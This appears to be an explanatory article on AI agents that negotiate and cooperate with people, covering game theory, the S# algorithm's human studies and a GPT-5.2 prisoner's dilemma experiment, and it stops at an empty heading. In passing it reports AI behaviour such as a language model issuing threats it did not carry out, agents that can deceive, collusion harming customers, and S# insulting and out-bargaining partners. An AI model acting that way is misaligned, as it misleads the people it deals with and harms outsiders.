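# AI agents that negotiate and cooperate with people who have different goals

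## What it means to cooperate with people who want something else

An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal, usually on somebody's behalf. Most current agents run on a language model, an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation and, given tools such as a browser or a payment account, carry out tasks. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Many tasks involve another party, such as a supplier who has to agree to a price, a colleague who would have to give up a meeting slot, or a customer asking for a discount. This other party is the agent's partner, whether human or machine, friendly or not. The partner usually wants some of the same things as the principal, and some that the principal would rather not give. Researchers on cooperative AI study how agents can reach lasting agreements with such partners. They take most of their vocabulary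 from negotiation research and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Shared goals, pure conflict and mixed motives

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, arranges situations by how far the parties' interests agree. The range runs from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the other, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs, to pure conflict, as in chess. Everything between is a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

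Most games fall between pure common interest and pure conflict. With two players who have two options each and who rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player typically gives two of the three a reason to work together, if only against the third. AI researchers nevertheless achieved their most famous multi-agent results in games of pure conflict, namely backgammon, chess, Go and poker. In the agenda's rough citation count, machine-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

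Tractability probably explains some of this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can look for the minimax strategy, the one with the best worst-case result. A computer can find that strategy efficiently once the game is written down, and the guarantee holds against any opponent. When goals are shared, a program can instead treat the team as one decision-maker and search for the plan with the highest common payoff, which *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of training environments for mixed-motive play, describes as joint-policy optimisation.

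When a partner has different goals, an agent that plans for the worst, as if facing an enemy, passes up deals that would have helped them both. If it instead plans as if they were a team, it assumes the partner will stick to the joint plan, when the partner may do better by leaving it. The agent's best policy depends on what this particular partner will do, which depends partly on what the partner expects of the agent.

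*EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can act on what others know and do not know. When agents shared a goal, most failures happened because a useful fact never reached the agent that needed it. In mixed-motive tasks, agents also had to judge whether to share a fact, and some revealed their private objectives so early that partners could block them. The mixed-motive tasks were not harder for every model. Kimi-K2.5 scored 9.3% on the hard mixed-motive tasks and 3.0% on the hard cooperative ones, while a few other models showed the reverse. A private goal can apparently give a model a clearer plan to follow.

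### A prisoner's dilemma with numbers

The standard small model of mixed motives is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders, A and B, each post the other a parcel at the same moment. To cooperate is to send the agreed goods; to defect is to send an empty box. The payoffs, A's first, are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

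If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so two traders who each choose sensibly get 1 each when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Both shortcuts described above fail here. Worst-case planning leads a trader to defect, since that guarantees at least 1, while team planning leads a trader to cooperate and get 0 if the other defects.

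The calculation changes in a repeated game, where the same players meet in the same situation many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Let δ be the probability of another round after the current one, and suppose B plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until A defects once and then defecting in every later round. A's expected total payoff then takes one of two values, depending on whether A cooperates or defects.

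- Cooperating throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defecting from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

A does at least as well by cooperating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains A 2 points once and loses it 2 points in every later round, so A breaks even if it expects one more round on average.

The threshold depends on how B punishes defection. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, forgives a defector who returns to cooperation. Against it, A can defect for 5 now, accept 0 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation, instead of getting 3 in both rounds. Defecting leaves A no better off only if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, so δ must be at least 2/3. Forgiveness helps when somebody defects by mistake, but sustaining cooperation with it requires a longer future. If the players know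 which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation all the way back to the first round.

This assumes that A knows B's strategy. If A thinks B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, the threshold for cooperating rises to 0.6 with these payoffs, because A now risks getting 0 in the first round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money, some for a single round and others for a random number of rounds. By their seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round where δ was high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% where it was not. Where δ also met the higher threshold that allows for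 doubt about the other player's strategy, 56% did, rising to 63% by the fifteenth game.

Experience and a long future both encourage cooperation, but a large minority of players still defect when everyone would gain from cooperating. The theory allows this because permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both stable once δ is high enough, and a player who expects defection does best by defecting. An agent that wants cooperation therefore has to change what such a partner expects.

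### A negotiation over two issues

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out haggling because its terms are fixed in advance. Most dealings between agents and people also involve choosing the terms. Suppose a café wants to buy a used espresso machine from a dealer, and they have to agree on the price and on whether the machine arrives this week or next month. Early delivery saves the café $300 in rental fees and costs the dealer $100 for a courier.

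| Delivery | Most the café would pay | Least the dealer would take | Total gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| This week | $1,300 | $900 | $400 |

The bargaining zone is the range of prices that both sides would accept rather than walk away. It runs from $800 to $1,000 for late delivery and from $900 to $1,300 for early delivery. Value creation means raising the total that the parties gain from the deal, which early delivery does here by $200. Value claiming means taking a larger share of that total. In this example the parties claim value only through the price, since each dollar the café saves is a dollar the dealer loses.

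A negotiator can claim most of the value in a deal and still do badly. Suppose the dealer never mentions the delivery date and pushes the price for delivery next month up to $980. The dealer gets $180 of the available $200, but would have gotten $200 from an even split of the gains from early delivery.

One well-known way to choose a price within the zone is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each gets without agreement. For early delivery at price p, the product is (1,300 − p) × (p − 900), which is largest at p = $1,100, where each side gains $200 and the product is 40,000. At $1,000 the gains would be $300 and $100, and the product only 30,000. Late delivery can yield at most 100 × 100, or 10,000, so the solution selects the delivery date as well as the price. The solution also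 depends on what each side could do elsewhere. If a second dealer offers the café a deal that would leave it $100 better off, the café's gain from the first dealer shrinks to 1,200 − p and the solution drops to $1,050. The solution is a standard for judging agreements, and real negotiators often fail to reach it.

They miss it partly because neither side can see the other's column in the table. The café can make the $400 deal possible by saying how much it needs the machine this week, but the dealer would then learn that the café might accept even a price of $1,290. If the café keeps quiet to protect itself, the two may settle on next month and lose half the gain.

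### When nobody can enforce a promise

Even a good agreement is worth little if one side doesn't keep it. Courts and payment platforms often enforce agreements, but where they don't, the parties have to rely on weaker safeguards.

Cheap talk consists of messages that don't bind the sender or directly change anyone's payoff. It should change nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and a defector would also promise to cooperate. Talk helps more when the players have a reason to match each other's choices. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does worse than if he had hunted hares. If a hunter says he will hunt stag and expects to be believed, he then has a reason to do it, which gives the other hunter good reason to believe him. A repeated prisoner's dilemma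 has a similar structure if the players expect to keep playing for long enough, so talk can help them settle on cooperation or explain what a punishment was for. S#, a learning algorithm from 2018, talks to its partners in repeated games for this purpose. Talk achieves less as the players' interests conflict more. In Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve, one can announce that she will drive straight on, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

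In a relationship, each party has a reason to keep its word, because it expects further dealings with the same partner and would lose them by cheating. This is what δ measured above. Each kept or broken promise is also evidence of whether the partner will keep the next one.

Reputation gives an agent something to lose with people it has not met yet. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes it as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral in brief encounters, as sellers on eBay do. Suppose a trader cheats once, gaining 2 points under the payoffs above, and then deals with four more strangers. If each has an even chance of hearing about it, and hearing about it leads to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation, the trader's expected loss is 4 points. The calculation fails if reports are false or if the trader can return under another name, which may cost software nothing. Players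 of the board game Diplomacy, including Meta's AI system Cicero, have only incentives like these to hold an alliance together.

### Four capabilities

The 2020 agenda groups the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding covers predicting the consequences of actions and what others will do, want and believe. Cooperation can fail for lack of understanding alone. For example, two researchers might be choosing a problem to work on together. One strongly prefers the first problem and would like company, while the other would enjoy either as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know what the first prefers, he may choose the wrong problem, leaving both worse off even though their interests don't conflict.

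Communication can repair that, unless someone gains by misleading the others. Then the parties may need costly signals, which are actions too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade in a hard course. Commitment means making promises or threats credible, and its effect depends heavily on its form. In the single-round dilemma above, a trader who binds herself to cooperate unconditionally invites the other to defect and take 5. If she can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Institutions are the norms, contracts, rating systems and laws that change the game itself. The agenda cites political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is the harder and more important part.

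The agenda also separates this work from AI alignment, the effort to make an agent pursue what its principal intends. Alignment is a "vertical" problem between one principal and one machine, while cooperation is a "horizontal" one between principals who each count. Solving alignment does not solve cooperation, because two perfectly aligned agents can still leave each of their principals with 1 point instead of 3. GovAI, the research centre of which Dafoe is president, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper led to a $15 million foundation for such research, the Cooperative AI Foundation. In June 2026, the foundation announced a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind and two other funders.

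### Competence, niceness and manipulation

Cooperative competence is how well an agent reaches its own goals in ways that also leave others better off, across many partners and settings. It is not the same as being nice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and warns against counting pure altruism as cooperativeness. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round with a partner that does the same. With a partner that always defects, it earns 0 while the partner earns 5 and has no reason to change. Tit-for-tat also earns 3 a round with the cooperative partner, but loses only the first round to the defector.

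An agent may also be able to deceive but seldom do it. Watching one game rarely shows whether an agent's behaviour reflects its ability or its tendency. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli lists reasons to distrust a language model's cooperative moves in a toy dilemma. The model may know the famous game from its training text, react to the wording, or recognise that it is being tested. Tilli also thought the models of the time were too weak at strategy for their cooperation to reveal much about their intentions. The other reasons still apply, but this last one is now weaker for the strongest models, since frontier models performed on par with people in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a game of conquest in which players must make deals with rivals.

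An agent's greater competence can help or harm its partner. A dealer's agent that works out how urgently the café needs its machine can propose early delivery, or it can ask for $1,290. To communicate well when goals partly conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others take as honest, and a deceiver needs the same skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent that can bind itself to honour an agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, even when the negotiators treat each other honourably. Sellers who cooperate on prices do so at their customers' expense, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats such collusion as a failure in its own right.

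The 2020 agenda hypothesizes that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. It argues that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, much as two chess players who train equally hard keep their relative strength. It also draws on history, citing the growth of tribes into cities and states. The cancelling argument seems plausible for evenly matched parties, but it offers little to a café owner who bargains alone against a dealer's highly capable agent. The agenda suggests that cheap talk may be safer than most cooperative skills because a partner can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit them, though this only protects a partner who notices that the channel has stopped being useful.

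## S#, a learning algorithm that talks to its partner

People can ignore cheap talk, so an agent that relies on it has to give them a reason to listen. S# (pronounced "S sharp") does this by announcing what it is about to do and then usually doing it. The computer scientist Jacob Crandall and his colleagues developed it after finding that even the best silent algorithm did not reliably get people to cooperate.

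### A contest among 25 algorithms

Economists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many algorithms for repeated games, often with one kind of game in mind. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 of them across all 144 two-player, two-option games. The algorithms played one another in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked them on six measures, including average payoff, the worst result against any partner, and how well an algorithm spread through a simulated population in which successful strategies multiplied.

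An algorithm called S++ came first or second on every measure at every match length. A generalised form of tit-for-tat had an average rank of about 15, and in average payoff it fell from 11th place in the shortest matches to 22nd in the longest. Tit-for-tat does well in prisoner's dilemmas, but it follows one fixed rule, and many of the other games need a different strategy. In the group's version of Chicken, both drivers get 84 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 33 and the other gets 100. Against a partner who never swerves, the best response is to swerve and take the 33, because a player who keeps retaliating gets 0. S++ learned to give way to such partners, but tit-for-tat does not learn, so it misses out on more payoff the longer the match lasts.

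Algorithms that minimise regret did even worse, with average ranks between 17 and 19, although the best poker programs use the same principle. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the partner. Suppose two players cooperate for ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, at 3 points a round. Each earns 30 points but would have earned 50 by defecting every round against the same moves, so each has a regret of 20. This calculation leaves out that a real partner would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. Poker has no cooperation to lose, but in a mixed-motive game minimising regret leads towards defection. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) had twelve people play a maze game with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, each paired with a regret-minimising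 method from computer poker. Eleven of the twelve pairs ended in mutual defection.

S++ avoided these problems when it played other algorithms, but not when it played people. Across four games, it and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in under 30% of rounds, and people cooperated about as rarely with each other. Crandall and colleagues counted a round as mutual cooperation when both players did their part in the Nash bargaining solution. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment of this kind in which 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, played at least 50 rounds of each game without talking. S++ earned roughly as much from human partners as other people did.

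Two copies of S++, however, did learn to cooperate with each other, so its strategies could support cooperation if the partner stayed with them long enough. In Chicken, the copies used bullying strategies against each other in the early rounds, and some pairs did not settle on swerving until after round 50. A person who sees a partner defect can't tell whether the defection is a punishment, an attempt at exploitation or a learning algorithm's experiment. The obvious remedy was to have the algorithm explain its moves.

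### How S# chooses what to do

S# is S++ with the ability to speak and respond to what the partner says. Before play begins, it uses the payoffs to compute a set of "experts". Each expert is a complete strategy for the game, and S# chooses among them. The version that people played against had 13. One expert secures the best worst-case payoff, and another is a simple learner that predicts the partner's next move and plays the best reply. Ten more come from five possible deals between the players.

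To find these deals, S# adds the two players' payoffs together with different weights and looks for the joint plan with the highest total. In the parcel traders' prisoner's dilemma, if S# puts nearly all the weight on its own payoff, the best plan is for S# to defect while the partner cooperates. Equal weights give mutual cooperation. S# also considers alternating between two plans from round to round. If it defected every other round against a partner who always cooperates, it would average 4 points and the partner would average 1.5, still more than the partner would get from mutual defection. S# then picks five deals that range from generous to greedy.

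S# creates two experts for each deal. One plays its own part and relies on the partner to do the same. The other is a trigger strategy, which punishes a partner who breaks the deal until the partner is worse off than if they had kept it. For example, a partner who defects once from mutual cooperation gets 5 points in that round instead of 3. One round of punishment, in which the partner gets 1 point, brings the total to 6, the same as two rounds of cooperation. S# therefore punishes for a second round, which leaves the partner with 7 points instead of 9, and then returns to the deal.

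S# narrows the experts down by two tests. It first estimates each expert's potential, the highest average payoff that the expert could expect to earn. For an expert that offers a deal, this is what S# would get if the partner went along. S# compares the potential with its aspiration level, a running estimate of how much it should be able to earn per round. It also checks which experts fit the last plan that the partner proposed. The experts that pass both tests form the set

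E(t) = {eⱼ ∈ E_cong(t) : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

where E_cong(t) contains the experts that fit the partner's proposal at round t, ρⱼ(t) is the potential of expert eⱼ, and α(t) is the aspiration level. If no expert passes both tests, S# disregards the proposal and uses the aspiration level alone, as S++ always does. It picks one expert from the set, follows it for m rounds, and then updates the aspiration level:

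α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

Here R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration level moves. Suppose the level is 4, R is 3 over the last 5 rounds, and λ is 0.9. Then λ⁵ is about 0.59, and the new level is 0.59 × 4 + 0.41 × 3, or about 3.59. An expert that offers mutual cooperation, worth 3 points, still falls short of that level. If the partner had instead answered a greedy demand with five rounds of defection, R would have been 1 and the level would have dropped to about 2.77, low enough for mutual cooperation to qualify.

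With a high starting aspiration level, S# therefore tries demanding deals first and moves to fair ones if those fail. It also tends to stay with an expert whose payoffs meet that level, so once cooperation meets it, S# has little reason to stop. This stability turned out to matter a great deal when its partners were people.

The same experts generate S#'s speech. Each one has a state machine that lists the situations the expert can be in, the events that move it from one to another, and the message to send at each change. Oudah and colleagues published the full machine for an early version in 2015. When the algorithm selects a trigger strategy for a fair deal, it proposes cooperation and warns that it will punish anything else. After good rounds it may say "Sweet. We are getting rich." If the partner gains by defecting, the machine moves to a punishment state, and the algorithm insults the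 partner with a message such as "You buffoon!" and announces a penalty. It says things like "In your face!" during the punishment, then says "I forgive you" and returns to the offer.

The same machines work in many games without being rewritten because nearly every game has some form of cooperation, punishment and forgiveness. S# can propose exact moves in a simple game. When each round has many moves, it uses looser terms, such as a "fair" solution or one in which "you get the higher payoff", and the partner has to work out the details.

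Talking also exposes S# to exploitation, since a partner could keep proposing cooperation and then defect. S# therefore gives less weight to a partner's proposals the more often the partner fails to act on them. It also stops talking when a partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

### What talk did for cooperation with people

Crandall and colleagues report three user studies with 220 people and 472 games. Many of these people never played with the finished algorithm, because the total apparently includes 58 people who played in silence and another 96 from the 2015 experiments. The main evidence comes from the final study, in which 66 volunteers played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game. In the Alternator Game, players do best by taking turns at the better outcome. In one version, one player gets 100 and the other gets 40 in a round, so players who alternate average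 70 each.

In all three games, people who could exchange messages with S# cooperated about twice as often as those who could not. Messages also doubled cooperation between two people, and S# did at least as well with people as people did with each other. Pairs of S# cooperated as often without messages as human pairs did with them, and far more consistently when they could exchange messages. Human pairs and mixed pairs also needed fewer rounds to reach two cooperative rounds in a row when they had messages.

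By the researchers' classification, S# sent more hateful or threatening messages than the people it played with, and less praise. Participants still gave S# and human partners similar ratings for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in these ratings.

Two features of the experimental design made S#'s task easier. First, the interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, and many participants couldn't tell. Telling people that they face a machine can reduce cooperation, so these results may not carry over to an agent that discloses that it is a machine. Second, people could send only the 19 messages available to S#, according to a preprint by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, *Cooperating with Machines* (2017). S# therefore never had to interpret a sentence that its designers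 hadn't foreseen, and the shared list made people sound more like S#.

Pairs of people did worse than two copies of S#, for two main reasons. After a pair had cooperated for two rounds in a row, S# seldom stopped cooperating, but many people did, and they almost always earned less as a result. A sizable share of people also didn't do some of what they had said they would, whereas S# usually did, because its messages described the plan it was about to follow. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if everyone had been loyal and honest in these ways and nothing else had changed, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#. The estimate is rough, since people who could trust each other would probably have made different proposals too.

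*Learn to Collaborate with Humans* (Chenlinangjia, 2015), a master's thesis that Crandall supervised, describes a similar pattern. The players who earned the most opened with fair proposals and stuck to them, while those who earned the least did not carry out what they proposed. Good players may do both for other reasons, but the pattern fits the view that talk helps mainly when players do what they said they would.

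### Manners, plans and firmness

S# may have succeeded because of its insults or in spite of them. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) gave S# and EEE#, a more lenient algorithm, the same four styles. One was warm and followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Another stated facts without emotion, a third belittled the partner and took credit for good results, and the last listened but never spoke. Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds, again without knowing what their partner was.

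People cooperated least with the silent version of S#, even less than with the rude one. Rudeness did lose the algorithm some goodwill. The warm and factual versions were the only ones that no other version beat on any measure, from earnings to how much people liked the partner. Those two differed very little, so avoiding insults seems to matter more than adding praise.

A follow-up study with 48 people tested why talking helped. The researchers took the warm version of S# and removed its ability to propose plans and to understand the partner's proposals, leaving only the friendly comments. This version showed no statistically significant improvement over the silent one on any measure. Most of the benefit of speech evidently came from telling the partner what S# planned to do.

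After a partner exploited it, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. People paired with EEE# earned more, because they could often exploit it without retaliation. Those paired with the warm or factual version of S# earned less but rated their partner just as highly. S# itself earned more than EEE#, partly by claiming value at its partners' expense. That might satisfy an agent's owner, but it is a reason not to treat the agent's own payoff as a measure of cooperative competence.

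### Taking turns at the better blocks

The simple games in these studies usually have one obvious cooperative outcome. Real dealings often have several, and the players have to agree on one. The Block Game, which Oudah and colleagues used in their 2015 experiments, has this problem by design. Two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks, which come in three shapes and three colours, until each has three. A player scores the sum of the numbers on their blocks if all three share a shape, all three share a colour, or no two share either. With any other set, the player loses points equal to a quarter of that sum.

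The squares are worth 40 points together and the triangles 10, so if one player takes the squares and the other the triangles, the split is very unequal. If they swap roles every round, each averages 25. Each player can instead collect three blocks that differ in shape and colour, for 18 points each round. That outcome is equal and needs little trust, but it earns each player 7 points less per round than swapping roles.

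To start taking turns, one player must first accept 10 points instead of 18. If the partner returns the favour, that player gets 50 points over two rounds instead of 36. If the partner doesn't, and the player can go back to the safe split for 18 points in the second round, the total is 28. Under that assumption, taking the risk raises the player's expected total if the chance of reciprocation is above about 36%. The threshold is lower in a longer game because the gains continue.

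Oudah and colleagues had people play 51 rounds with each other or with an early version of S#. In one experiment, nobody could talk. In another, human pairs could talk freely, while the algorithm spoke to its partners through a small humanoid robot but could not respond to what they said. It either commented only on what had happened or also announced its plans. Each row below describes 12 pairs, and the fractions apparently come from pairs that split their play between two outcomes.

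| Pairing | Took turns at the squares | Smaller or less unequal deals | One player always took the squares | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, silent | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Two people, talking | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Person and algorithm, silent | 1.5 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Person and algorithm, comments only | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Person and algorithm, comments and plans | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the effect came from the plans, as in the later study of manners. People in this experiment could see that their partner was a robot, and nine of the twelve pairs still reached the richest cooperative outcome. The algorithm earned more than the talking human pairs in the second half of the game. With only 12 pairs in each condition, the gap between nine and seven could easily be chance, but the gap between nine and 1.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

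### Why silent people and silent bots fail together

Without talking, a person and the algorithm seldom found the better deal, although two copies of the algorithm found it after about 30 rounds. Five years later, the same laboratory investigated why in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020), using a version of the game called the Block Dilemma. The researchers kept the rules but paid people the value of their blocks in cents, and did not tell them in advance that there would be 15 rounds. They called taking turns at the squares "Efficient Cooperation" and the safer deals, in which each player collects a decent set every round, "Aloof Cooperation".

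The study began with 20 pairs of people. Ten pairs could talk freely, and the other ten had to stay silent behind blinders that hid their partner's face. None of the silent pairs took turns at the squares. They rarely fought or bullied each other, and most settled on the safe outcome. Many of the talking pairs took turns, some from the first round. The talking pairs earned $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for the silent pairs.

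Pairs of bots running S#, by contrast, often ended up taking turns at the squares even without messages, and they almost never chose the safe outcome. They took longer to settle than people did, and it was more common for one bot to take the squares every time. The aspiration level explains much of this. It starts too high for the safe outcome to qualify, so S# first tries either to keep the squares for itself or to take turns. S# considers the safe outcome only after these attempts have failed for some time.

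The mismatch led to poor results when people played with S#. Forty-five people played with a robot arm that had a screen for a face and used S# to choose its blocks. When the robot gave no signals, the pair cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and in many rounds both players lost money. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot announced its strategy, and it also rose when the robot only showed facial expressions and talked about its feelings.

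| Who played | The person's earnings per round | The partner's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, talking | $1.08 | $1.08 |
| Two people, silent | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Person and robot that announced its strategy | $0.76 | $1.04 |
| Person and robot that did not | $0.46 | $0.76 |

Talking helped both the robot and its partner. With talking, the partner earned only a little more than people in silent human pairs, while the robot earned nearly as much as people in talking human pairs. In 12 of the 22 games in which the robot could announce a strategy, it proposed always getting the squares itself. People proposed this for themselves in only four of those games. S# bargained hard and often got the better deal, which the cooperation rate alone would not show.

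People might also have cooperated less because their partner was a robot. To test this, Whiting and colleagues replaced the robot with a human assistant who secretly picked the blocks that S# selected. Ten participants played this way in silence, believing that their partner was an ordinary player. The results looked much like those with the silent robot. There was more fighting than when two people made their own choices, and participants earned about half as much as people in silent human pairs. S#'s strategy therefore seems to have caused most of the drop in cooperation, though with ten people in each group the difference in overall cooperation was only marginally significant.

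Whiting and colleagues conclude that people weigh risk and fairness as well as efficiency, while S#'s choices depend almost entirely on efficiency. A player who silently gives up the squares can't know whether the partner will take it as an offer or as weakness, so it makes sense for people to prefer an outcome that is equal in every round and doesn't depend on a stranger's goodwill.

But the experiments do not isolate this preference. Some silent players may not have noticed that taking turns at the squares paid more. Even among the pairs who could talk, one agreed before the first round to alternate between red and blue blocks, which pays less, and never checked the arithmetic. Other silent players may have seen the better deal but had no way to settle who should go first. Of the 45 people who played with the robot, 36 proposed or agreed to take turns at the squares at some point, but only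 12 made it their first proposal. Time probably matters too, since two of the twelve silent human pairs in the 51-round Block Game found the better outcome.

Talk could address all of these problems, as one pair of players showed. They had worked out that taking turns at the squares was best, but the first player kept the squares, reasoning that whoever picks first could get away with it. In round 5 the other player wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would work. That player retaliated in round 6, and neither got a valid set. The first player gave up the squares in round 7, and they alternated until the end. S#'s designers had programmed the same sequence of offer, threat, punishment and renewed cooperation into its state machines.

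### What language models have replaced

Language models now make it unnecessary to write those state machines by hand. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. In some conditions, they could chat with it in their own words. The model needed no list of permitted messages or precomputed set of experts. The study involved 234 people, including a group who played each other. The researchers told those who played with the model that their partner was an AI.

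Each person played seven games against a fresh copy of GPT-5.2, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Without chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. Chatting once before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. S# had to keep explaining itself because its strategy kept changing. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so it had less to explain once a game had started.

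The game favoured cooperation. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points, a lone defector earned 37, and mutual defection earned each player 17, so grim trigger could sustain cooperation if the chance of another round was at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35%. The actual chance was 80%, yet people who couldn't talk still defected about half the time. Crandall's group found that S++ needed communication to cooperate with people, and a much more capable partner evidently needs it too.

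Disloyalty has also persisted. Cooperation broke down at some point in 27% of the games that began with a conversation and in 32% of those with chat before every round. The person defected first in 82% and 95% of these breakdowns, respectively.

The language model was less dependable than S# at carrying out threats. S# derives its messages from the strategy it is following, so when it threatens a partner, it is normally programmed to carry out the punishment. A language model's words and moves don't have to match. When chat was available before every round, players kept their conditional promises to cooperate 98% of the time, but carried out only 50% of their threats after the partner defected. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this gap to the human participants. However, their figures pool both speakers, and their coding shows that people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in that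 condition, so GPT-5.2 probably made most of the empty ones. Not punishing a defection may repair a relationship, but a partner who notices the pattern has less reason to take the next threat seriously.

The experiment also doesn't show how a language model would handle the problem S# failed to solve in the Block Dilemma. In this prisoner's dilemma, the most efficient outcome also rewards both players equally in every round, so nobody had to choose between a safe deal and a richer one that required trust. The experiment covered a single game between two players, whereas S++ had performed well in 144 games against partners that included determined bullies. Crandall's laboratory has since moved on to studying groups, where players must also decide whom to cooperate with.

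## How people treat a partner they know is a machine

In most of the experiments with S#, people did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. A business that sends an agent to bargain with its suppliers may not want to hide that the agent is a machine, and may not be legally allowed to. People often cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with another person, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty. It is common but far from universal. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the research, reports that AI partners do not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

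Whether a reputation for good behaviour helps depends on why people hold back. Some may expect the machine to cheat them, and a good reputation should help with that. Others may expect it to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage, so a good reputation could make things worse.

### The same bot under two labels

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of having a machine as a partner from the effect of being told that the partner is a machine. The researchers recruited 698 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half played with another person and half with S++, the silent algorithm on which S# builds. The researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner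 was a person or a machine and lied to the rest.

| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 170 people | 180 people |
| S++ | 160 people | 188 people |

Across both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with S++ and 41% of the time with each other. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with S++ held steady. But people cooperated less with a supposed bot in every part of the game, and disclosure lowered cooperation with S++ by about ten percentage points. These figures imply that people cooperated with S++ about 51% of the time when they believed it was human and about 41% when they knew it was a bot. They cooperated with partners they correctly believed to be human less often than with the hidden bot but more often than with the disclosed one, at least until late in the game, when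 cooperation between people had fallen to the disclosed bot's level.

Labelling the partner as a human or a bot made no clear difference to people's first move. By the second round, people who thought their partner was human had about 60% higher odds of cooperating than those who thought it was a bot, after allowing for what the partner had done in round one. People's odds of cooperating more than doubled if the partner had cooperated in round one, a larger effect than that of the label. The partner's behaviour over 50 rounds did not cancel the label's effect.

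The researchers truthfully told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and advised them that, according to the data, people do better if they treat it as a human. These participants behaved like those who got no advice. The advice may well have been sound, since people who cooperated more with the bot also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), although a cooperative partner would raise both a person's cooperation and their earnings.

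Part of the ten points may come from the algorithm's reaction to how people treated it. S++ started with an aspiration level of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and lowered that level as people defected. The level fell further when people knew S++ was a machine, which made the algorithm less likely to try for mutual cooperation. An algorithm that lowered its aspiration level more slowly might have lost less from disclosure.

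### Distrust or exploitation

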